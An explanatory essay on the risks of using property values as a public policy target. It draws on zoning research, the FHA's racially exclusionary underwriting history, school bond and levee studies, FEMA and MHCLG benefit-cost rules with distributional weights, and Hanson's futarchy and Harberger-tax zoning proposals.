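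Louie, Mondragon and Wieland reject these objections in *Response to Furth* (2025). They say that the results are the same when they use income per person and population separately, and that anything that shifts demand will show how builders respond, even if population is partly a result of supply. They also found the same results using changes in demand from the growth of remote work. A hidden difference could explain their findings only if fast-growing constrained cities had unusually large expansions of supply for some other reason, which is the opposite of the usual account of those cities.

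Their answer on measurement is less conclusive. The indices that researchers use for regulation and geography may be mostly noise. If so, cities with truly strict rules would be spread across both groups, and the groups would look alike even if rules mattered a great deal. The three economists accept that this is possible, and say it would mean that researchers know little about how regulation affects supply. That would weaken the earlier evidence based on the same indices, but it would not show that restrictions are harmless. Howard and Liebersohn, whose work the three economists cite in support, say in *Reply to Jason Sorens on Housing Supply Deregulation* that readers should not take their 2021 paper as an argument against deregulation.

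Louie and colleagues concede that some localities and neighbourhoods forbid certain kinds of building, and that this probably affects prices there. They claim that it does not affect affordability across the metropolitan area, perhaps because people and builders can go elsewhere. For a council, the concession is the most important point, because even if they are right, one town with a property value target could still benefit from scarce housing.

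A council that restricts building to meet its target may not be able to undo the damage quickly. Brookings (2026) concludes from recent research that "upzoning", or changing the rules to allow denser building, should not be expected to bring a large or immediate increase in homes. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effects of such reforms, as shown by an exchange between Stacy, Freemark and Lo (2026) and their critics in *Econ Journal Watch*.

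### Keeping people out

An official who wants to protect prices may restrict who can live in an area as well as how many people can. The US government did this in the 1930s and wrote down its reasons.

Congress created the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) in 1934 to insure lenders against losses on home loans. The insurance let lenders offer larger loans over longer periods, so the FHA's opinion of a house affected who could afford to buy it. The FHA could lose money if a borrower stopped paying and the house had fallen in value, so it had an ordinary financial reason to care about future prices. Its *Underwriting Manual*, issued in the mid-1930s and revised in 1938, explained how its valuers should judge a property and the surrounding area.

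The manual told valuers to look for "adverse influences" on a neighbourhood, including smoke, noise, heavy traffic and "inharmonious racial groups". According to the manual, a neighbourhood would remain stable only if "the same social and racial classes" continued to live there, because a change would generally lower values. It recommended restrictive covenants, deed clauses that barred people of other races from living in the houses. Developers who wanted FHA insurance for a new estate therefore had a reason to include them.

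The FHA treated a Black family and a smoky factory as the same kind of risk because both could reduce what a white buyer would pay. But smoke harms whoever breathes it, while a Black neighbour could reduce the price only because buyers were prejudiced or expected later buyers to be. A lower price does not show whether the cause was harm or prejudice. Prices also leave out the loss to families who were not allowed to bid, which could be large. These families had fewer homes to choose from, often paid more for them, and missed any gains in value that white owners received.

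The FHA's belief that prices fell when non-white families moved into a neighbourhood was also doubtful. *Property Values and Race* (1960), by the economist Luigi Laurenti, compared neighbourhoods that non-white families had entered with similar all-white ones. In most cases prices had held up at least as well. The FHA could also create evidence for its own belief. If it refused to insure loans in a mixed neighbourhood, fewer people could buy there, and prices might fall as a result. Even if exclusion had raised prices everywhere, that would not have justified the policy, because the excluded families would have been no better off.

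Historians agree about what the manual contained but disagree about how much effect it had. Kenneth Jackson's *Crabgrass Frontier* (1985) gave a large role to another federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which refinanced the loans of struggling homeowners and graded neighbourhoods on maps, colouring the lowest grade red. Jackson argued that the HOLC made racial judgements about neighbourhoods systematic, and that the FHA and private lenders adopted those judgements. Richard Rothstein's *The Color of Law* (2017) treats federal policy, including the FHA's, as a main cause of segregation.

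Later research suggests that the FHA was more responsible for redlining, and the HOLC's maps less so, than earlier accounts held. Amy Hillier's *Redlining and the Home Owners' Loan Corporation* (2003) found that few lenders had access to the maps and that many had avoided the same areas before the maps existed. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, by Price Fishback and colleagues, examined loan records and found that the HOLC had lent to many Black homeowners, whereas the FHA had largely avoided Black borrowers and older urban neighbourhoods from the beginning.

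It is hard to estimate how much less segregated American cities would have been without the FHA's manual. Private lenders, estate agents and white residents were already excluding Black families, and many of the neighbourhoods that the FHA avoided also had old houses and low incomes, which a lender with no racial prejudice might have considered risky. Whatever the size of the manual's effect, the case matters for choosing a target because a large public agency decided that protecting property values was a reason to exclude people by race, and it could not have seen the harm by looking at property values.

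### Benefits that buyers do not pay extra for

A council can also raise prices by spending on what buyers like instead of what residents need. The evidence on school buildings is unusually good because American school districts often ask voters to approve borrowing for them, and some of the votes are very close.

Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *What Works and for Whom*, collected the results of these votes in 29 states. They compared districts where a bond narrowly passed with districts where one narrowly failed. A district where the bond wins 51 per cent of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49 per cent, except that it gets the money, so any later difference is likely to come from the spending. Since a district that loses one vote may win the next, they restricted the comparison to districts that did not pass another bond later. They conclude that school capital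 spending improves test scores on average, and that spending on heating and ventilation or on removing pollutants helps pupils notably, while sports facilities have no measurable academic benefit.

The detailed price figures come from Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer's (2024) working paper, an earlier version of the article. It covers about 14,000 bond elections in districts that taught 71 per cent of American pupils. After a bond passed, districts spent about $1,500 more per pupil on buildings and equipment over five years. Test scores were 0.08 standard deviations higher after eight years, and house prices were about 9 per cent higher. The standard deviation is that of district average scores, which vary less than individual pupils' scores.

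These averages conceal large differences between types of project, which the researchers identified from the text on the ballot papers:

| What the bond paid for | Change in test scores (standard deviations) | Change in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, ventilation and air conditioning | +0.20 | No significant change |
| Health and safety, such as removing pollutants | +0.15 | No significant change |
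| Plumbing, roofs and furnaces | +0.15 | No significant change |
| Science and computer equipment | +0.15 | +11% |
| More or better classrooms | +0.10 | +14% |
| Sports facilities | +0.08, not significant | +17% |

Across all types of project, the correlation between the effect on scores and the effect on prices was −0.07, close to zero. *Targeted infrastructure spending can boost student outcomes* (Lafortune, Biasi and Schönholzer, 2024), a summary for general readers, repeats the contrast between ventilation and sports facilities. A council with a property value target would build sports facilities rather than improve ventilation in hot classrooms.

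The bond also raises the property tax, so an unchanged price means that buyers do value ventilation, at roughly what the work would cost them. They valued sports facilities at much more than the cost. Biasi and colleagues suggest that households prefer improvements they can see and enjoy. A buyer who visits a school will notice a new running track but may never ask what the air is like in a classroom in June.

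The figures for each type of project also need some caution, because more than two-thirds of the bonds the researchers could classify paid for several types at once, with three on average, and the ballots rarely showed how the money was divided. The 17 per cent for sports facilities is therefore the effect of bonds that included them, often along with classrooms or other work. The pattern largely held when the researchers changed their methods, including when they accounted for the other projects in the same bond. Where the effect on scores was statistically insignificant, there could still be a small one.

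The results show that house prices are a poor guide to learning. A price rise after a bond could mean that pupils learned more, that the town got a better stadium, or both, so if learning is part of the goal, the council has to measure it directly. The results don't show that sports facilities are a waste, since residents may use the track and enjoy the matches, and test scores leave out much of what parents want from a school.

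The average rise in prices seems to come largely from state grants, which do not add to local taxes. When Biasi and colleagues counted only spending that districts financed themselves, an extra $1,000 per pupil raised prices by just 0.8 per cent. Using the same reasoning as Brueckner's test, they infer that districts spend roughly the right amount on average. But if buyers undervalue ventilation because they can't see it, a district could be spending too little on it without this showing in prices.

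Averages also hide where the money does the most good. In the third of districts with the most pupils from poor families, test scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations and house prices by 15 per cent seven years after a bond passed. In the third with the fewest, neither rose detectably. Because prices and scores rose in the same districts, a state that used house prices only to decide which districts to help would have chosen fairly well, but it would have gone wrong if it had then used them to choose the projects.

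House prices near schools can change even when the schools have not improved. Billings, Macartney and colleagues (2022), in *Selection Into Public Service*, used narrowly decided school board elections and found that home values rose in the neighbourhoods of newly elected members. The effect came from members not affiliated with the Democratic Party. A board that judged itself by nearby house prices would have counted this as success, although the researchers found no matching evidence that the local schools had become better at teaching.

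### Moving costs to neighbours

A levee is an embankment that stops a river from spreading over the land behind it. The blocked water may rise higher on the opposite bank or further along the river, so a town that builds a levee can make its own homes safer but other people's homes more likely to flood.

Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, estimated both effects for levees that the US Army Corps of Engineers had built since 1990. Using homes that sold more than once, they compared how prices changed after construction behind the levee, in nearby unprotected areas where the flood risk had increased, and in places the levee did not affect. Homes behind the levee gained about 2.8 per cent in value, while those in the areas at greater risk lost as much as 1.1 per cent.

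The loss per home was smaller, but it affected more property. Bradt and Aldy put the total gain at $862 million and the total loss at $631 million, in 2019 dollars. Counting only the protected areas would therefore give a figure almost four times the net gain of $231 million.

A council might not notice the harm if it falls outside the council's boundary. In 30 per cent of the projects, the levee increased flood risk in counties other than the one it protected. Officials in the protected county would see higher prices and collect more property tax, while the other counties would bear the falling prices and lost tax revenue. Those officials could cause this harm without intending to, simply by approving projects that raised values in their own county.

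Many levees can still be justified. Protecting a dense town may be worthwhile even if more water reaches a few farms, particularly if the town compensates the farmers. The combined price effect in this study was also positive. But that figure excludes construction costs, and for most of the projects where Bradt and Aldy could find those costs, the total costs exceeded the benefits. They warn that their comparison leaves out maintenance and wider effects on the regional economy. How the government decides which flood projects to fund is a separate problem from what a single town does.

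A town can lower prices next door without harming its neighbours. If it opens an excellent library, some buyers may choose it over the next town and prices in the next town may fall, but the library there is no worse and the people who still buy there pay less. A levee, by contrast, increases the flood danger to other homes. To tell the two cases apart, a council has to check what happened to the neighbours' water, air or roads, because their house prices could fall equally in both.

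Prices may also be slow to reflect the danger. Bradt and Aldy found suggestive evidence that households learn from recent floods how a levee has changed their risk. If so, someone who buys an unprotected home in a dry decade may pay too much for it. A council that checks prices soon after construction may also find little sign of damage on either side of its boundary.

The losses also fall heavily on poor households. In an earlier draft by Bradt and Aldy (2022), households in the poorest fifth whose flood risk increased lost home value equal to 4 to 5 per cent of their income, a larger share than for richer households. Protected households in the same fifth gained about 10 per cent, so counting only them would make levees look like a policy that helps the poor. After a levee was built, white and Asian households appeared more likely to move into the protected areas, and Black households more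 likely to move into the areas where it had increased the risk.

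## Public spending rules that count property value

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds levees to reduce flood losses. Congress requires the benefits of the Corps's water projects to exceed their costs, and much of the benefit that analysts can price is the property damage a levee would prevent. A rule like this can steer money towards expensive property even though nobody has chosen property value as a target. If two levees cost the same, the one protecting more valuable buildings is more likely to pass. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the proxy M is the benefit-cost ratio, a project's estimated benefits divided by its costs, and the agency accepts only projects where M reaches 1.

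One can find out whose interests such a rule counts by changing one fact about a project at a time, such as the value of the homes, the number of residents, or whether they own or rent, and seeing how much the benefit-cost ratio changes. In American flood protection, the ratio depends heavily on the value of the buildings and much less on who lives in them.

### From avoided damage to a ratio

McGee's 2021 law review article *A Place Worth Protecting* traces the Corps' test to the Flood Control Act of 1936. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps communities pay for protection against future disasters, applies a similar test because the law requires its projects to be cost-effective.

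An analyst estimates how likely each size of flood is in any year, how much damage it would do, and how much of that damage the project would prevent. In simplified form, the benefit is

B = A × Σ pᵢ(Dᵢ − dᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the yearly probability of a flood of size i, Dᵢ is the damage it would do without the project, dᵢ is the damage it would do with the project, and A is the value today of saving one dollar in every year of the project's life. The ratio is B divided by the cost of building and maintaining the project.

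Suppose a flood with a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year would destroy a fifth of the value of every home it reached. An area with 100 homes worth $600,000 each would lose $12 million, and an area with 300 homes worth $150,000 each would lose $9 million. In either place, a $5 million wall would stop this flood for fifty years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, A is about 25.7, so the wall's benefit is $6.2 million in the richer area and $4.6 million in the poorer one. The benefit-cost ratios are 1.24 and 0.93, so only the richer area qualifies, although the wall would protect three times as many households in the poorer one.

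Unlike this example, FEMA's version counts buildings at their replacement value, the cost of rebuilding, which leaves out the land. Two identical houses therefore count equally even if one stands in a fashionable suburb and sells for three times as much. The rule favours large, expensively built homes and business premises more than expensive locations. Where the difference in price is mostly land, the gap between the two areas would be smaller than the example suggests.

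FEMA's analysts also count deaths, belongings, infrastructure and interrupted services. But Headwaters Economics, an American research group that wants the test reformed, points out that the analysts can add lost wages and environmental benefits only as a supplement to property losses, and can't count a shrinking tax base or indirect economic losses. Most of the benefit from saving a rented house goes to the landlord. The tenant may lose a job or have to leave town after a flood, and the ratio will reflect little of this.

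For some small projects FEMA skips the calculation and uses a standard benefit, whatever the house is worth. In 2021 that benefit was $205,000 for raising a house above flood level. In 2023 FEMA used a similar shortcut for buying homes and clearing the site, up to a cost of $360,000. Cheap homes fit under that limit more easily, while expensive homes add more to the calculated benefit of a wall. This may partly explain the pattern Headwaters Economics describes, in which wealthier communities generally get levees and sea walls while poorer ones get buyouts and have to move.

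### Who receives protection

Richwood, West Virginia, is a city of about 2,100 people, more than 30 per cent of whom live in poverty. About 43 per cent of its properties face severe flood risk. Over fifty years it sought money from the Corps, the Department of Agriculture and FEMA, and Headwaters Economics reports that low property values kept the benefit-cost ratio too low every time. In 2016 nine inches of rain fell within 24 hours. The flood destroyed 100 homes and damaged 80 more, and the nursing home and grocery store closed. Headwaters Economics gives no figures for the ratios or the cost of the works, so high engineering costs may also have kept the ratios low.

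Cedar Rapids, Iowa, allows a closer comparison, between two sides of the same city. After a flood in 2008, the Corps assessed projects on both sides of the river. It approved funding for the east side, which had high property values and a Quaker Oats plant, but not for the lower-income neighbourhood on the west side.

The evidence from grant awards is harder to interpret. In the first round of FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme, 94 per cent of the money went to what Headwaters Economics calls wealthy coastal states. The largest grant, $50 million, went towards a levee in Menlo Park, California, where Facebook's campus alone was worth $2.5 billion. But coastal states also have many people at risk of flooding, and rich towns can pay engineers and economists to prepare applications. FEMA says that it uses the benefit-cost ratio to decide which projects are eligible,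 not to rank them, so the ratio can keep a project out of the competition but doesn't explain why FEMA chose Menlo Park over other eligible applicants.

*Disparities in the distribution of flood adaptation resources could be curbed by equity-weighting* (Clase, 2024), written for Princeton University, describes a study of New York City that avoids this difficulty by looking at the ratios themselves. For each building, Joe Lockwood and colleagues calculated one ratio for buying it out and another for raising and "wetproofing" it (letting floodwater in but limiting the damage). Each ratio compared the cost with the damage avoided over fifty years. By the usual method, the ratios were highest in census tracts (small statistical areas) with fewer disadvantaged communities.

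Academic studies have a similar gap. *A review of flood mitigation benefit-cost analyses’ inclusiveness of environmental watershed effects* (2025) covers 29 analyses of flood projects. Of these, 87 per cent put a money value on protecting property, while about four-fifths left out how the benefits were distributed.

### FEMA's distributional weights

A distributional weight is a multiplier that counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer household. Economists derive it from the idea that each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being as income rises. If the value of one more dollar falls in proportion to income raised to the power η, then a household with income I gets the weight

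w = (M / I)^η

where M is the median income. The exponent η sets how quickly the value falls. With η = 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to a household with half the income, and with η = 0 every dollar counts the same.

FEMA's *Interim Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024) sets η at 1.4, drawing on happiness surveys, people's willingness to pay for insurance and their preferences about time. I is the median household income of the census tract where the building stands. In one of the report's examples, a tract in Dearborn Heights, Michigan, had a median income of $52,053, compared with $69,021 nationally, which gives a weight of 1.5. A building there that would cost $200,000 to replace counts as $300,000.

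Suppose households in the richer of the two flood areas earn twice the median and those in the poorer area earn half of it. The weights are then about 0.38 and 2.64. In the richer area, the $12 million loss becomes about $4.5 million, and the ratio for the $5 million wall falls from 1.24 to about 0.47. In the poorer area, the $9 million loss becomes about $23.8 million and the ratio rises from 0.93 to about 2.44, so only the poorer area now qualifies.

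FEMA's own rule would not produce this reversal, because it never lets a weight fall below 1. The richer area would keep its $12 million and both walls would qualify. FEMA chose this minimum so that no project would lose eligibility, but it is inconsistent with the reason for having weights. If a dollar matters less to a household on twice the median income, its weight should be below 1. Because FEMA does not rank projects by the ratio, the weights also did not affect which eligible projects would receive money when there was not enough for all of them.

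FEMA capped the weight for the poorest tracts at 3.7. Without the cap, the tract with the lowest recorded median income, $2,514, would have had a weight of 103.3, and a $200,000 building there would have counted as $20.7 million.

FEMA weighted only the value of buildings. It found that many of its other standard values were population averages, which already included a kind of weighting. For example, a life saved in a poor area counts as much as any other if every life has the same standard value.

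Lockwood and colleagues' results suggest that weights would make a practical difference. When they recalculated their ratios for New York with weights, the ratios rose substantially in places such as the Bronx and Jamaica Bay. This shows which projects would have higher ratios, but not which ones FEMA would then fund.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4, one of two documents FEMA had cited to support these weights. The circular covers the analysis of regulations, so revoking it did not by itself remove the weights from FEMA's grant calculations. But FEMA had described its method as interim and open to revision, so applicants should check the current version.

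### Land value uplift in England

England's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) uses land prices more openly. When it considers paying to clean up a derelict site for housing, one of the main benefits it counts is land value uplift, the rise in the site's value when its use changes. The fourth edition of its Appraisal Guide (MHCLG, 2026) calls land value data "the primary means of assessing the private benefits of a development".

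In the guide's example, the finished homes on an old industrial site would sell for 300. Building them costs 130, fees come to 30, and the developer needs a normal profit of 40. That leaves 100, which is the most a developer would pay for the land. The land is worth 50 in its present use, so the uplift is 50. Analysts then add effects on other people, such as a more pleasant view for the neighbours, and subtract any benefit that would have occurred without the project. They divide the result by the cost to the public sector. A ratio of at least 1 counts as acceptable value for money, 2 as high and 4 as very high, although benefits without a price can move a project into another band.

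MHCLG's method avoids the worst mistake of a council that maximises property value, which is turning down worthwhile homes because they would make existing ones cheaper. It treats a fall in the price of existing property as a transfer from owners to buyers and tenants. The transfer cancels out in the total, so the extra homes would count as a gain.

But uplift does favour expensive areas. Consider two derelict sites, each with room for 100 homes and each needing £4 million of cleaning that a grant would cover:

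| | Expensive area | Cheap area |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of 100 homes | £35m | £28m |
| Building costs, fees and normal profit | £25m | £25m |
| Value of the cleaned land | £10m | £3m |
| Value in its present use | £1m | £1m |
| Land value uplift | £9m | £2m |
| Ratio to the £4m grant | 2.25 | 0.5 |

Homes in the cheap area sell for 20 per cent less, but the uplift there is 78 per cent lower because building costs are the same in both areas. A small percentage error in forecast sale prices likewise produces a larger percentage error in the uplift. If the forecast is 5 per cent too high, the true uplift is £7.25 million in the expensive area and £0.6 million in the cheap one.

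The problem was political as well as technical. Simon Dancer, in a commentary for people who work in economic development, wrote that politicians in the north of England wanted the Treasury to deal with uplift in its review of the Green Book, the government's general manual for appraising spending. There is a reasonable case for using uplift, since high prices partly reflect good jobs and transport, and a home in an expensive area may do more for the person who moves into it than a home elsewhere. But prices also reflect how much money buyers have, and the uplift figure does not distinguish between the two.

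A large uplift also raises doubt about whether a grant is necessary. In the expensive area, a developer could pay the £4 million for cleaning and still come out £5 million ahead. Unless something such as a lack of credit prevented it, the developer would probably build the homes without public money, and the grant's true benefit would be close to zero. MHCLG warns that a high ratio made up mainly of private benefits may be a sign of this. In the cheap area, nobody would build without help, so the grant would add homes, although it would need another £2 million of benefits to neighbours or the wider area to break even. If analysts honestly adjust for what would have happened without the grant, expensive areas lose much of their advantage. This adjustment is difficult because the developer, who knows most about what would have happened, is also applying for the grant.

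Successive editions of the guide have kept uplift and added to it. In the second edition, DLUHC (2023), as the ministry was then called, told analysts to rely less on the ratio alone and to pay more attention to who gains and where. It also introduced an assessment of how new housing affects the wider area in places undergoing regeneration. In the third edition, MHCLG (2025) updated the environmental effects and kept a full chapter on uplift. The 2026 edition also kept uplift, but it added effects on health, simplified how analysts report value for money and put more emphasis on how much confidence an analysis deserves. The University of Birmingham's *MHCLG Appraisal Guide Update 2026* notes that the Treasury released its new Green Book at about the same time, following the 2025 review.

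The ministry also changed the figures that analysts use when they have no valuation of a particular site. MHCLG's *Land value estimates for policy appraisal* (2026) gives each council area five levels of house price and three densities of building, where an analyst might otherwise have used a single average. It also sets a minimum land value, equal to an allowance for affordable housing plus ten times the price of farmland. The ministry reasons that a landowner would not sell for less, so any scheme that goes ahead must produce at least that much. This should help cheap areas, where the ordinary calculation can give a very low figure. But if a scheme is viable only because of a grant, the grant itself may have paid for some of that minimum value. An applicant who may choose among the fifteen combinations of price and density also has some room to choose a flattering one. The ministry asks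 analysts to test how far the result depends on such assumptions, because sites and local housing markets vary so much.

### The argument over weights

England also allows distributional weights. MHCLG's technical annex uses an exponent of 1.3, which gives a weight of 3.60 to a household in the poorest tenth and 0.31 to one in the richest. Social tenants are spread across the income range but concentrated near the bottom, so their average weight is 1.75. A rent subsidy that saves a tenant £35 a week therefore counts as a net benefit of £26.25 a week after subtracting the cost to taxpayers.

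Many economists prefer not to use weights. The $5 million wall in the poorer flood area prevents $4.6 million of damage, so building it makes the country slightly poorer. The wall is worth about $15,400 to each of the 300 households, but sharing the $5 million among them would give each about $16,700, so on these figures they would be better off with the cash. These economists therefore think flood agencies should fund whatever prevents the most damage for the money, and governments should help poor people through taxes and benefits.

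That argument is convincing if the compensation is actually paid. McGee replies that defenders of the unweighted test often make unrealistic assumptions about how the gains will reach other people. An agency with a budget for flood protection usually can't offer cash instead, and raising taxes to pay for transfers has its own costs. If the poorer area gets neither the wall nor the money, its residents don't benefit from compensation that the country could have paid.

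McGee also argues that the unweighted test fails even as a measure of efficiency, because it leaves out the unemployment, homelessness and poor health that follow when a flood drives people from their homes. This may be the best reply, since it doesn't require agreement about inequality. The wall in the poorer area falls short by only about $370,000, or roughly $1,230 per household. If the omitted losses exceed that amount, the wall passes without any weights.

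Weights can also fail to help the people they are meant for. FEMA's weights depend on an area's median income, so a wealthy landlord with buildings in a poor tract gets the full multiplier, while a poor family in a rich tract gets none. Tenants may even pay higher rent once the area is safer. MHCLG's example is better here because it starts from the incomes of the tenants who receive the subsidy.

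Some local governments now score projects with points instead of dollar values. After voters approved $2.5 billion of borrowing for flood works in 2018, Harris County in Texas scored projects on several criteria, with the neighbourhood's social vulnerability making up 20 per cent of the score. Residents of richer areas whose projects moved down the list complained that the county was mixing social policy with engineering. Charlotte-Mecklenburg County in North Carolina awards points for factors such as whether emergency vehicles could get through. One official there said the county's earlier reliance on federal buyout grants had given nothing to people who did not own property. Points make it easier to include such factors, but somebody still has to decide how many points each is worth, and a committee's scores may be harder to challenge than a dollar estimate.

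The remaining complaint is that the exponent is arbitrary. FEMA uses 1.4, MHCLG uses 1.3, and the simplest textbook formula implies 1. How much this matters depends on the decision, as the two flood areas show:

| Exponent | Weighted loss, richer area | Weighted loss, poorer area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | $12.0m | $9.0m |
| 1 | $6.0m | $18.0m |
| 1.3 | $4.9m | $22.2m |
| 1.4 | $4.5m | $23.8m |
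| 2 | $3.0m | $36.0m |

The poorer area ranks first with any exponent above about 0.2, so someone choosing where to build one wall doesn't need an exact exponent. At an exponent of 1, the poorer area's loss counts exactly three times as much as the richer area's, which matches the ratio of households. The two ratios match because homes and incomes differ by the same factor of four, so every household loses the same share of its income.

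The exponent matters much more when deciding how much to spend. Moving from 1 to 2 doubles the largest sum the agency could justify spending on the poorer area, and the evidence is not good enough to rule out either value. An analyst who leaves out weights is still choosing an exponent of zero, which implies that $1,000 matters as much to a rich household as to a poor one. MHCLG requires analysts to show weighted results beside unweighted ones, so a minister can at least see when a project passes only because of the weights.

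## Markets that choose policies by predicted property value

FEMA and MHCLG rely on analysts to estimate a project's effect on property, and applicants have reasons to make the figures look favourable. Hanson would take the estimates from traders instead, because traders lose money when they are wrong. He calls the general system futarchy. Voters or their representatives choose a measure of what they want, and the government adopts a policy if market prices imply that it will raise that measure.

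### How a decision market works

Suppose a council is deciding whether to build a bypass. It opens two markets in a contract that will pay $1 for every $1,000 of the town's average home price five years from now. Trades in one market count only if the council builds the bypass, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't. Once the council decides, everyone who traded in the market for the rejected option gets their money back.

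A trader who expects an average price of $320,000 with the bypass will buy the contract in that market at $310. She expects to make $10 if the council builds the road. If it doesn't, her trade is cancelled and she loses nothing. Purchases like hers push the price up. If the contract ends at $312 with the bypass and $305 without it, the council builds the road. In Hanson's 1996 note, traders exchange cash for shares in local real estate, and the same rule for cancelling trades applies.

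Traders do not choose the goal. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that somebody must still choose an objective and a measurable outcome to represent it, and that a handful of people may do this even where everyone votes on the result. A council that adopts futarchy with property value as the outcome therefore keeps all the faults of that measure.

Market prices are also noisy. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that simple futarchy isn't much help with decisions whose effects are smaller than the noise. Suppose a town's 1,000 homes are worth $300 million, and the market's estimate of that total randomly drifts up and down by 1 per cent. Those $3 million swings would hide the effect of one liquor store, so the council could not use the market to decide whether to allow it.

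### Hanson's scheme for zoning

Hanson's solution for zoning begins with a Harberger tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger. Each owner declares a value for their property, pays a yearly percentage of it in tax, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared amount. *Unihedge* (2021), a proposal for a crypto prediction platform, describes this as a balancing act for the owner, since a low declaration saves tax but makes it easier for someone else to buy the property.

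Suppose an owner would not willingly sell her house for less than $400,000, and the tax is 5 per cent a year of the value she declares. If she declares $350,000, she saves $2,500 a year but loses $50,000 of value if somebody buys the house. She gains on average only if the chance of a buyer at that price is below 5 per cent a year. If she declares $450,000, she pays $2,500 more a year, and gains on average only if the chance of a buyer at that price is above 5 per cent. Her declaration will therefore be near $400,000 if the yearly chance of a buyer is about equal to the tax rate, and further from it otherwise.

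Hanson prefers declared values to sale prices partly because every property would have a current declared value, based on the same terms of sale. Declared values should also be closer to what each property is worth to its owner, and so depend less on the tastes of the marginal buyer, which determine sale prices. A long-settled resident who loves the local park could declare a high value, which would give the park more weight, although she would pay more tax. Tenants could not do this because they don't own their homes.

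Many owners would hate the idea that a stranger could buy their home at any time. Hanson first suggested giving the old owner a right to take the property back quickly for 1 per cent of the buyer's newly declared value. He later decided that this right was mostly unnecessary, because the old owner could buy the property back at the new price. This right could also obstruct someone who had just bought a whole block to redevelop, if former owners took back single plots and demanded far more for them.

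The scheme then attaches separate values to each proposed change in the zoning rules:

1. An open auction, held a month ahead, decides which proposal the city will consider for each area on a given day. The fee subsidises betting on whether the proposal will pass, which helps alert the owners it would affect.
2. A week before the decision, each property right splits in two. One applies if the city approves the change and the other if it doesn't, and different people may hold them.
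3. The owner declares a value for each. Both equal the ordinary declared value unless the owner changes them. Anyone can buy either right at its declared value, but control of the property passes to the buyer only if the condition is met.
4. On the day of the decision, the city adds up the differences between the two values. It approves the change if the sum is clearly and consistently above zero.

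The city needs to count only the properties for which the two values differ. For example, the owner of a corner plot wants to open a liquor store:

| Properties | Total value without the store | Total value with the store | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner plot | $300,000 | $420,000 | +$120,000 |
| 2 houses next door | $600,000 | $540,000 | −$60,000 |
| 3 houses across the street | $900,000 | $870,000 | −$30,000 |
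| 994 other homes | $298,200,000 | $298,200,000 | $0 |

The sum is +$30,000, so the city allows the store. That sum is 0.01 per cent of the town's property value, far too small to notice in the price of a contract on the total.

### Losers and inflated values

The five neighbouring owners lose $90,000 between them and receive nothing. Hanson tried to add a way for winners to compensate losers but couldn't make it work. One difficulty is that owners who expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate their losses. He instead suggests rejecting any proposal that creates too many big losers relative to winners, so that its backers have to look for a version that spreads the losses more evenly. This would protect some owners, but it would also block some changes with a large total gain, and someone would have to set the limit on big losers.

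The scheme also gives owners a cheap way to cheat. Suppose the store would cost the neighbours $200,000 instead of $90,000, so that the sum is −$80,000 and the proposal should fail. The owner of the corner plot adds $1 million to the value declared for the case where the city allows the store, which raises the sum to +$920,000. A week later, with the change approved, the owner cuts the declaration back to $420,000. The extra tax is

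$1,000,000 × 0.05 × 7/365 ≈ $960

The owner runs little risk of a forced sale, because nobody wants to overpay by $1 million. Hanson would also collect the tax in conditional cash, so the owner would owe this $960 only if the change passed. The neighbours could respond by inflating their declared values for the case without the store, at the same low cost. The decision would then depend on which side was willing to declare higher values.

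To fix this, Hanson proposes replacing the sum of declared values with the prices of a financial asset. The asset is a claim on all future tax on a property. Investors could trade these claims, including one version that applies if the city approves a zoning change and another that applies if it doesn't.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $1 a year forever is worth $20 today. If the store permanently adds $120,000 to the corner plot's declared value, the owner pays an extra $6,000 a year in tax, and the claim to that tax rises by $120,000. If the owner inflates the declaration by $1 million for only one week, the claim's holders receive a single extra payment of $960. The claim then rises by $960 instead of $1 million, as long as traders know that the higher figure is temporary. The owner could try to convince them that it is permanent by keeping it high for longer, but this would cost $50,000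 a year in tax.

The owner could also try to push up the price of the claims directly. Hanson expects this to fail because investors can easily create more claims and sell them to anyone who pays too much. That is plausible for a large, busy market but less certain for claims on the tax from one corner plot, which few people outside the street would know how to value. Hanson would subsidise market makers, who always quote a price at which others can trade, but that price contains little information if no informed traders use it.

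Future tax revenue is harder to fake than property value, but it is no better as a measure of residents' welfare. It still leaves out tenants and people who would like to move in, and a proposal for new homes could still fail because scarcity raises the values that existing owners declare for their property.

### Prices that people act on

A price can become less informative once a government starts to use it. In *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, Bond and Goldstein (2015) modelled a government that looks at a bank's share price before deciding whether to help the bank. They concluded that a government may sometimes do better by committing itself to rely less on market prices.

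In the working paper version (Bond and Goldstein, 2011), each trader has partial information about the bank's prospects. Traders dislike risk, so they bet less on what they know when the result is more uncertain. The government sees the share price and has some information of its own. If it takes corrective action by helping banks in trouble, it reduces the losses of traders who thought the bank was stronger than it was. Traders then face less risk, so they trade more heavily on what they know, and the price becomes more informative.

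This benefit comes only from the government's own information. Traders can already see the price, so help that depends on it doesn't make the rest of the result any less uncertain. For a given quality of information, the amount that traders bet on it is proportional to

(1 − k) / ((1 − k)²V + k²N)

Here V is a trader's remaining uncertainty about the bank, measured as a variance, and N is the variance of the error in the government's own information. The government uses that information to offset a fraction k of any change in the bank's prospects. Suppose V is 1 and N is 0.5. If k is 0.3, the expression is about 1.31. If the government relies only on the price, k is zero and the expression is 1, so traders bet about a quarter less on what they know.

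The effect reverses when the government amplifies good and bad fortune, for example by closing weak banks, because relying on the price then makes it more informative. A city could face either case. Renewal grants for neighbourhoods where prices are falling would be corrective, while new infrastructure where prices are rising would amplify the difference. House buyers are not stock traders, so the size of the effect in a city could be quite different, and the 1.31 is not a forecast.

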